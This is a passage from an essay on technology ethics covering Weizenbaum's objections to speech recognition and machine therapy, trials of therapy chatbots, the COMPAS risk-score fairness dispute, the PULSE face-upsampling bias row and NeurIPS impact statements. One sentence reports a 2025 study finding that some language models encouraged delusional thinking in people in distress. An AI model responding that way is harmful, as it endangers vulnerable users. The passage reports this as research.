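McCarthy took Weizenbaum to mean that the Defense Department was paying for speech recognition research to snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied writing or implying this. He had written that the project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". Separately, he gave his own opinion that governments and other large organisations would use the technology for snooping once they had it. The first claim is about the sponsor's purpose and the second is about later use, so evidence for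 one is not evidence for the other.

The sponsor's military purpose is well documented. Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt (1974) wrote *Military Applications of Speech Understanding Systems* for ARPA, the Defense Department research agency that was funding the work. They proposed that pilots of single-seat aircraft could control equipment by voice while their hands were busy, that field observers could dictate reports, and that speech input could lighten the work of officers hunting submarines from patrol planes. For the 1980s and 1990s they imagined automatic translation and computerised "staff officers". Most of these systems would have helped soldiers rather than replaced them, so "fully automated battlefield" was an exaggeration. Telephone monitoring was not among their five areas of application, which supports Weizenbaum's insistence that he had not attributed that purpose to the sponsor.

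Weizenbaum's forecast about snooping was based on a New York Times report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and used computers to sort them. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet process speech. The agency had a use for such computers, since its transcribers worked by ear. In the same issue of *Cryptolog* that reviewed Weizenbaum's book, Mary Ann Harrison complained that colleagues thought the transcribers merely threaded tape through a machine and collected the printed pages.

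The forecast came true, although the scale is uncertain. In May 2015 The Intercept reported on secret NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described programs that turned phone calls into rough, searchable transcripts, and their use in Iraq and Afghanistan. They did not establish how many ordinary people's calls the agency processed in this way. Militaries also adopted speech recognition for the kind of use that Turn and colleagues proposed. Pilots of the Eurofighter Typhoon, for example, can operate some cockpit functions by voice.

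Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost, and this led him to miss most of the benefits. If governments and a few rich organisations had been the only ones able to afford speech recognition, they would have decided what it was for. Instead it became a free feature of ordinary phones. Deaf people use it to read live captions, people who cannot use a keyboard use it to write and control computers, and doctors use it to draft notes. For some of these people it surely meets a pressing need.

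Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, made the better forecast. He agreed that speech machines might make large-scale wiretapping "irresistible", but added that they might free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He was less confident than Weizenbaum in deciding which innovations were dangerous. His caution was justified. Weizenbaum predicted a real harm, but unless the eavesdropping outweighs everything else people do with the technology, he would have been wrong to conclude that nobody should build it.

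A few researchers might not have prevented the eavesdropping by refusing to work on speech recognition, because the NSA had the budget to hire others. They could have delayed it, though, and Weizenbaum did not think a scientist's duty to refuse depended on whether the refusal would succeed.

### Therapy by machine

By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could see no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders but harms both the patient and the surgeon. He argued that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients mainly as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He thought a patient treated by a computer would likewise come to see himself as a mere object, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would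 be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

The comparison with lobotomy is weaker than it looks, because lobotomy often left patients apathetic or disabled, so a doctor who cared only about results had good reason to reject it. Weizenbaum needed a case in which the patient feels and functions better but has still lost something. His remarks about surgeons come closer, but they describe a change in the surgeon rather than in the patient.

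Lederberg turned the disagreement into questions that could be investigated. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helped patients at a reasonable cost. He suspected that a machine might help in the way a book does, since the patient must do most of the work in therapy. On this view, the secretary's request for privacy is ambiguous evidence that she took the program for a friend, since people also want to be alone when they write in a diary.

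For decades these questions seemed to have little practical importance. As late as 2015, Sandvig wrote in *What I'm Reading This Week* that the debate the book belonged to had "now passed by", and gave computer psychotherapists as his example. Language models then made fluent conversation easy to produce. In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode, combining speech recognition with a conversational program. Days later, The New Republic recounts, the company's head of safety posted that she had felt "heard & warm" after talking to it about stress. She wrote that she had never tried therapy but that this was probably it.

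Trials now partly answer Lederberg's second question. In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial in the journal NEJM AI of Therabot, a chatbot that uses a language model. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

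This is good evidence that the program helped, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving any attention at all. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which the maker of an ordinary app may not do.

Liana Spytska's trial, published in BMC Psychology the same year, compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists in treating 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. On one standard scale, anxiety fell by 30% among the women who used Friend and by 45% among those who saw a therapist three times a week. But few patients can see a therapist that often, and for many the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment.

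A good average result can also hide dangerous failures. Also in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested how language models respond to people in distress and found that some encouraged delusional thinking. Families have since sued chatbot makers over users' deaths, although those cases mostly concern general-purpose and companion chatbots rather than programs that clinicians designed and tested.

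Several American states passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Utah required mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricted what their makers could do with users' data. Nevada barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental-health care. Illinois went furthest, prohibiting anyone in August from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals could still use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting tasks, but could not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make treatment decisions by itself.

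Illinois thus adopted something close to Weizenbaum's conclusion, but for a different reason. The law's stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers. Somebody who shared McCarthy's view could support the law until a chatbot is shown to be safe and effective, then ask the state to repeal it, but Weizenbaum would have objected to that chatbot too. The law also exempts self-help materials, so regulators may have to decide whether a given chatbot is more like a therapist or, as Lederberg suggested, a book.

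### What a trial could not settle

Weizenbaum's claim about self-image is partly a forecast that researchers could test. They could ask patients before and after treatment whether they think of themselves as machines, whether they believe other people can understand them, and how readily they confide in friends. They could then compare patients who used a chatbot with those who saw a therapist. The trials of Therabot and Friend measured symptoms instead. Therabot's high ratings do not answer the question either, because a supporter may take them as a sign that patients felt respected, while Weizenbaum would probably have seen the same illusion he noticed in the 1960s.

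The effect on a whole culture would be much harder to measure, since it might take a generation and have many other causes. Lederberg offered some historical evidence against such an effect, observing that the most savage tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more of it than others. He argued that people who study life as a mechanism are usually too impressed by its complexity to sacrifice anyone to an ideology. His examples suggest that cruelty does not require a mechanistic view of people. But a few examples cannot show that such a view is harmless, and Weizenbaum feared everyday coldness as well as atrocity.

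Suppose, though, that good studies found that patients who used a chatbot became less depressed but also came to think of themselves a little more as faulty machines. McCarthy could call that a cure with a side effect that the patient is free to accept. Weizenbaum did not see how it could be a cure "in any reasonable sense", because he counted a person's understanding of himself as part of his health. More data would not resolve their disagreement about what therapy is for. A patient who cannot find or afford a therapist may also judge the matter differently from either man, and neither man's argument establishes how much that patient's choice should count against a harm to everyone else.

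## The COMPAS risk score: why no setting was neutral

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of decisions that demand wisdom, but by the 2010s American judges were consulting a program called COMPAS when deciding whom to keep in jail. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), designed it to help prison and probation officials place, supervise and treat offenders.

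According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. It rates three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a violent crime. The scale is relative, so an 8 means that the person ranks fairly high within a comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and treats the weighting of the answers as a trade secret. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says critics are wrong that the score uses 137 inputs, because most of those items measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

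Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges also used them in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty there to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record and the risk score. Yet the report with the score included a warning against using it to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long.

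The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and in July 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to base the length of a sentence on it or treat it as the deciding factor in whether somebody could live safely under supervision. It also required written warnings, including one that COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing".

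### One table, two measures of fairness

Two months before that ruling, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people with two years of later records. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend (a "flag"), and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For black and white defendants the results were:

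| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants who had no new arrest (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white defendants who had none (349 of 1,488). These shares are the *false-positive rates*. The *false-negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom the score had rated low, was higher for white defendants (48%) than for black defendants (28%).

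Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It used the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people flagged by COMPAS who were later arrested again. The PPV was 63% for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). ProPublica agreed that the PPV was about 60% for both groups, but answered that the mistakes still affected the groups unequally.

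Each side was right about its own measure. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has reason to care about the false-positive rate, because it is the chance that the score will wrongly count against people like him. A judge sees only the score and cannot know who will stay out of trouble, so she has reason to care that a flag means the same thing for every defendant.

The gap in false positives does not depend on ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as flags. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Differences in criminal record and age explain some but not all of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex,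 earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

ProPublica made a mistake in selecting its data. Among people it could not follow for two years, it removed those with no new arrest but kept those who had one, so its data contained too high a share of reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rate of new arrests at 36.2%, rather than the 45.1% in ProPublica's data. Correcting the mistake lowers the positive predictive values but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates.

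### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by building a slightly better score. Her proof needs only three quantities besides the false-positive rate (FPR): *p*, the share of a group who reoffend; PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend; and FNR, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. For a group of N people:

1. The group contains pN people who will reoffend and (1 − p)N who will not.
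2. The score misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.
3. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) / PPV flags in total.
4. The remaining share of the flags, 1 − PPV, is wrong. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongly flagged people.
5. The false-positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves:

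FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score works equally well on two of these measures in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend (PPV = 0.6) and the score misses 35% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.35). The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of these) | 325 | 195 |
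| All flagged (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 542 | 325 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely as a harmless person in group B to be flagged, although the calculation contains no prejudice and no information about race. ProPublica's data follow the same pattern, since 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again.

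A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To lower group A's rate to 19% without changing the share of flagged people who reoffend, the score would have to miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova made a similar calculation for COMPAS and found that the share of black reoffenders missed would have to rise to about 70%. Alternatively, the court could let the share of flagged people who reoffend differ between groups. If it required a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 35% in both groups, 68% of flagged people in group A would reoffend but only 48% in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best option. The court could do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, but American constitutional law makes it hard for a court to treat people differently by race.

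The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score's flags are never wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They asked that a given score mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that the same be true of non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three requirements only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or prediction is perfect, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

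COMPAS met neither condition. Given two defendants, it ranked their risks correctly only about 64% of the time in ProPublica's data and 68% in Northpointe's study. Somebody therefore had to give up one kind of equality, whether by choice or without noticing. It is easy not to notice, because a developer who trains a score to predict arrests as accurately as possible will often end up close to Northpointe's kind of fairness without comparing it with ProPublica's.

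### Whose choice it is

A defender of neutrality can accept this result and still reject the conclusion many people draw from it, that a risk score cannot be neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. A judge working without a computer also makes mistakes, and those mistakes also fall unequally on groups with different rates of reoffending. On this view, the score supplies a prediction, and a court or legislature decides which mistakes it would rather make.

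The defender can add that the same flag, based on the same score, may help or hurt a person depending on how officials use it. If a probation officer uses it to offer drug treatment, a person flagged by mistake gets help they did not need. If a judge uses it to refuse release, that person may lose months of freedom.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used instrument, is designed to keep prediction and policy apart. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. As Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*, the scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into a recommendation to the judge using its own framework, which reflects "local circumstances and values".

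Critics answer that a score reflects choices made before any court sees it. Northpointe decided where "low" ends and "medium" begins, and a busy judge may well accept the label. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) calculated in *Code is law* what would have happened to 1,440 of the Broward defendants if judges had relied on the score alone. Jailing everyone with a score of 4 or more would have meant jailing 577 people who were not arrested again and releasing 73 who were. With a cut-off of 7, those numbers would have been 239 and 275.

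Engel and colleagues call COMPAS biased against defendants because low cut-offs produce so many needless detentions. Their charge holds only if a needless detention is about as bad as a missed reoffender. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a needless detention, and anyone who accepts the higher figure would want a low cut-off. People who think it much worse for the state to jail a harmless person would want a high one. No cut-off is neutral between these views. Even choosing the one that produces the fewest total mistakes means treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

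The choice of what to predict is less visible than the choice of cut-off. COMPAS is supposed to estimate the risk of a new offence, but ProPublica and Northpointe both checked it against new arrests, and many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police catch three-quarters of them in the first but only half in the second. The records will show 300 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. A score that predicts these records perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as higher risk on average, although people in both reoffend at the same rate.

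Nobody knows how much of the difference between black and white defendants in Broward County comes from policing of this kind. A developer might say that arrests are the best data available, a version of the argument about biased data that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru later had in public. That may justify using arrests, but it is also a reason to call the result a risk of arrest. A judge who reads it as a risk of crime is relying on an untested assumption about the police.

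The impossibility result is therefore weaker evidence against neutrality than people often suppose. It shows that anyone who acts on imperfect predictions must favour one kind of fairness over another, but not that the choice is built into the program. The labels and the use of arrests are better evidence, because Northpointe chose both when it designed the product. But even under Miller's principle, the gap in false positives would not count as an embedded value, because accurate prediction reasonably justifies it.

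The defender's argument also requires courts to know they have a choice. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin had not yet checked the score on its own population. A legislature cannot weigh false positives against false negatives if the seller has not told it how many of each to expect.

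### What the maker could have known

Northpointe could not have removed the conflict, but it could have measured the error rates and published them. The method already existed, and ProPublica took it from a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined 532 men on a work-release programme. A different risk score had wrongly rated 42.7% of the black men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools and found that often only the developers had tested them. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias in the scores. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that such scores might worsen unjust disparities in the courts. He called for the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but according to ProPublica, it did not.

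Unequal false positive rates were therefore a foreseeable harm by the time Broward County scored these defendants, even though mathematicians had not yet explained why the disparity was so hard to avoid.

Northpointe could also foresee that judges would use the score when deciding on prison sentences. The New Atlantis, a magazine, reports that makers of risk scores have insisted their systems are meant only to suggest who might be suitable for alternatives to prison, while judges have admitted giving longer sentences because of a score. If makers regard this as misuse, they ought to discourage it. But after the Loomis ruling, the company, now called equivant, published a page titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announcing that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Although the page quoted the court's condition that judges observe the "limitations and cautions", the company had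 still advertised this use and can hardly disown it.

### What judges did with the scores

A risk score has little effect, good or bad, if judges ignore it. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compared more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the change, people with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. If COMPAS caused both changes, someone who cares most about keeping people out of jail could welcome it, while someone who cares most about racial equality could not. However, the comparison may also reflect other changes in the courts over the same period.

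Randomised trials avoid that problem, though the available ones tested the PSA, not COMPAS. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected bail hearings. The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on about 1,900 cases. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA and about 25% with it, but the judge made wrong decisions at the same rate either way.

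Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have set cash bail for more people who would have committed no crime if released without it. A large language model tested in the judge's place in 2024 also did worse than the judge, although models have improved greatly since then.

In Utah, the PSA was more lenient than the judges. Imai and colleagues report a trial of 9,855 cases in which judges decided from the files alone, without a hearing. When judges did not see the PSA, 52.7% of cases ended in cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release without it. When they saw it, the figure was 46.1%. The same scores thus came with recommendations that were harsher than the judges' decisions in one state and more lenient in another. The local frameworks and the judges both differed, so the trials do not show which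 mattered more, but the contrast supports the defender's claim that a score's effect depends heavily on who uses it and how.

Risk scores have also had modest effects elsewhere. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, reports that earlier research, mostly on pretrial detention, found minimal and unfairly distributed effects that tended to fade. It also notes sharp differences in sentences between people who scored just above and just below the low-risk cut-off, so a cut-off that a developer or agency chose for convenience can matter a good deal to people who score close to it.

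Courts still use these tools. Engel and colleagues named New York, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California and Florida among the states whose judges receive COMPAS scores, and as of June 2026 dozens of American jurisdictions gave judges the PSA. Researchers have meanwhile turned to asking whether detention or bail would make any difference to the person in front of the judge, a question that the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe left out.

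An ordinary risk score predicts only what will happen if the court does not intervene. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would also account for what would happen if it did. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, and some would reoffend either way. Cash bail would prevent others from committing a crime and lead a fourth group to commit one. To use such a score, officials would have to assign a number to how bad it is to impose bail on someone in each group. Imai and colleagues work through several possible sets of numbers but have not built a triage score for any court, and their method cannot determine which numbers a legislature should use.

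## Asking AI researchers to predict the harms of their own work

In June 2020, someone gave a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to a free online demo of PULSE, a model from researchers at Duke University, and got back a sharp portrait of a white man. Other people got white-looking faces from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI researchers then argued in public about what causes such faults and who should look for them. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, had just begun an experiment in requiring all authors to discuss the possible harms of their work.

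### How PULSE invented a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presented a program meant to turn tiny, blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones. At its highest setting, the program took an image 16 pixels square and returned one 1,024 pixels square, so each input pixel became 4,096. The missing detail cannot be recovered, because a huge number of different faces shrink to the same 256 pixels. Earlier programs, trained to keep the average error per pixel low, tended to produce something like an average of the possible faces, which looks smeared. PULSE instead searched for a single sharp face that would match the input when shrunk.

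To find one it used StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia had trained on photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, *z*, into a picture of a face, G(*z*). PULSE started from a random *z*, shrank the resulting face, compared it with the input and adjusted *z* to reduce the difference. It repeated this 100 times, which took about five seconds. A face counted as a solution if

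‖shrink(G(*z*)) − input‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. This objective does not measure whether the face looks like the person in the photograph. A white man's face is as good a solution as Obama's own if it shrinks to nearly the same pixels. The first public version of the code also returned a face when the search had failed to find one that fitted.

### Whether the data was to blame

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, offered an explanation on Twitter on 21 June: "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." The generator had learned mostly from pictures of white people. If someone trained the same system on a dataset from Senegal, LeCun added, everyone would look African. Andrey Kurenkov reproduced the thread in The Gradient, an online magazine.

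Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was "sick of this framing". In a tweet preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, she wrote, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she had given with Emily Denton.

LeCun answered that he had never said bias came *only* from data. He listed other sources, including a model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it, but maintained that the data was clearly the cause in this case. He also thought data was now the main source of bias in general, because modern networks learn which features of an image matter, whereas engineers used to choose them by hand. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that this framing relieves the designer of an algorithm from thinking about hidden assumptions in the design.

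After the row, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. They changed the region in which PULSE searched for faces, and separately ran many more searches from random starting points. Neither seemed to make a difference. They also took 100 photographs from each group in FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, sex and age, and counted how often PULSE found any face that fitted. It succeeded for 79.2% of the black faces, 83.4% of the white ones and 90.2% of the Latino ones. These differences are too small to explain the whitening, and are in the wrong order, although the test did not record what the resulting faces looked like. The remaining possible explanation was StyleGAN itself. An earlier study by Joni Salminen and colleagues had found that 72.6% of the faces it generates look white and 10.1% look black.

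This supports LeCun, but the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model and the same picture of Obama with a different search method. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that he blamed PULSE's selection method. His few examples do not outweigh the Duke team's tests, but they make it less certain that the data was the whole cause.

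LeCun's tweet explained why the faces came out white, whereas Gebru's was about harm. LeCun's Senegalese example helps her case, since a PULSE trained in Senegal would still turn a blurred photograph of one person into a convincing portrait of somebody who does not exist. Better data would change which people the program misrepresents. If a police force treated such a portrait as a likeness of the person in the photograph, an innocent person of any colour might be arrested, and the fault would lie in the program's objective and in the decision to use it for identification.

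### Researchers and engineers

LeCun also thought that avoiding bias was a job less for machine-learning researchers than for engineers, because the consequences of bias are "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in ...". That is true of immediate consequences. PULSE embarrassed its makers, but nobody went to jail because of it, whereas a defendant might go to jail because of a risk score. One of LeCun's defenders added that researchers have to use the same flawed datasets as their predecessors to compare results, and that stating the flaw should be enough.

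However, PULSE shows how one group's work can pass a flaw on to another's. The Duke team used Nvidia's face generator instead of training their own, and so inherited its bias toward white faces, a risk LeCun described later in his thread. An engineer who built a product on PULSE would have inherited the bias too. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge she could not understand how the head of an industrial laboratory could fail to acknowledge that research sets norms for engineering. LeCun replied that he had "absolutely never, ever said or even hinted" that research does not set such norms.

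The fault was foreseeable. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Anyone working on faces in 2020 could have known of this result. Raji called the failure to test PULSE on people of colour astounding negligence. The Duke researchers had evaluated it on a standard collection of celebrity portraits, and admitted afterwards that these were "problems that we weren't initially thinking about". They could have found the problem without a theory of society by testing PULSE on a few dozen photographs of different people.

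Fabian Offert, a scholar of digital media, asked why the Duke researchers had used faces at all, since the university's press release said the method might sharpen images in medicine, microscopy and astronomy. Faces are plentiful and impressive, but he thought the responsibility that comes with using them outweighs those advantages.

### A proposal to change peer review

The idea that reviewers should make authors think about harm was two years old by then. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published as a blog post in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists routinely advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms. They compared this to doctors writing about a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They wanted reviewers to require that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive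 and negative".

Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject a sound paper because it would do more harm than good. They wanted the researchers to describe the laws or further inventions that could make the work beneficial. They were stricter about grants and careers, arguing that taxpayers should not have to pay for research that will hurt them and that universities should hold it against researchers if they kept choosing harmful projects. Hecht later told Quartz that having to publish statement after statement about negative impacts is "going to affect people's decisions".

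They expected researchers to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. Their best answer is that researchers already make such predictions when they say their work will help patients or save energy, so they cannot plead ignorance only when asked about harm. They also claimed that many harmful uses are predictable, but their example was that driverless cars would severely disrupt the job market. They said this had been obvious for years, yet as of 2018 it had not happened. They called the harms of social media obvious in advance too, a judgement that may reflect hindsight bias.

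As a first test of which harms a paper must discuss, they suggested any relevant harm that the press had already covered widely. Reviewers could easily apply this test, which would have caught the bias in PULSE but not the effect of CFCs on ozone or any other new harm. It would still help stop researchers from ignoring known dangers, which is useful because many harms in this field are repeats.

### The NeurIPS rule and what authors wrote

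For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the rules were unclear about how the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, they could reject it on ethical grounds.

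Some researchers doubted that computer scientists were qualified for the task. Eytan Adar had warned in 2018, in response to the original proposal, that the results might be closer to "speculative fiction". Others resented the work, although in a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, most of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had asked someone outside their team for help.

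*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. Roughly 10% of papers in effect declined to answer, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". The share that declined was 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning and 25% among papers on theory, so three-quarters of the theory papers gave an answer even though the conference allowed them to decline.

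Authors also tended to write more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They acknowledge that this is a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit without calling it positive. Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 statements, sorted the contents by theme, and found the same tendency. Some authors added one sentence of warning at the end of a list of benefits, and one team wrote that its work "does not have any negative societal impacts".

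Efficiency was the most common theme in the sample, appearing in 30% of statements, usually as a benefit. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors used "bias" to mean a purely statistical error and others to mean discrimination, and it was not always clear which they meant. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, though often they named only a field, such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when effects might occur, usually just as "immediate" or "long-term". Authors who recommended precautions sometimes assigned them to engineers, companies or lawmakers and sometimes to researchers, but sometimes did not say who should take them.

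A common argument was that a paper only improves on existing methods and therefore adds no new danger. A team working on three-dimensional models of people said its contribution was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. Each such claim may be true by itself, but a hundred small improvements can take a field from blurry fakes to perfect ones, and all hundred teams could have made the same claim. This is another case of the problem of many hands, with the contributions spread over years.

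The people writing the statements were also unrepresentative. Ashurst and colleagues found that 65% of the papers had an author at an American institution, while three of the 1,898 had one in Africa. Authors are more likely to think of a harm if it could happen to them or to someone they know.

Still, the rule had some effect. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers that NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, had published before the rule. The authors praised their work mainly for its performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm. The two sets of papers are not strictly comparable, because Birhane and colleagues chose famous ones, some from as early as 2008. Yet a jump from almost nobody to a large majority, in the year of the rule, is hard to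 attribute to anything else. Researchers can evidently name harms if a conference asks them to, but few could have chosen different projects as a result, since most wrote their statements after finishing the research.

### Did the predictions come true?

Neither study compared the predictions with later events. This would be difficult, because nobody can score a warning that a method "could be misused" at some unspecified time. But a few papers from 2020 have since become important enough to justify checking their predictions by hand.

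The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper predicted that people would use such models for disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays, all of which happened. It also reported tests of the model's biases, which showed that the model associated most occupations with men. It did not discuss users who would confide in a chatbot or become attached to it, although people had done so in the 1960s with ELIZA, a far simpler program.

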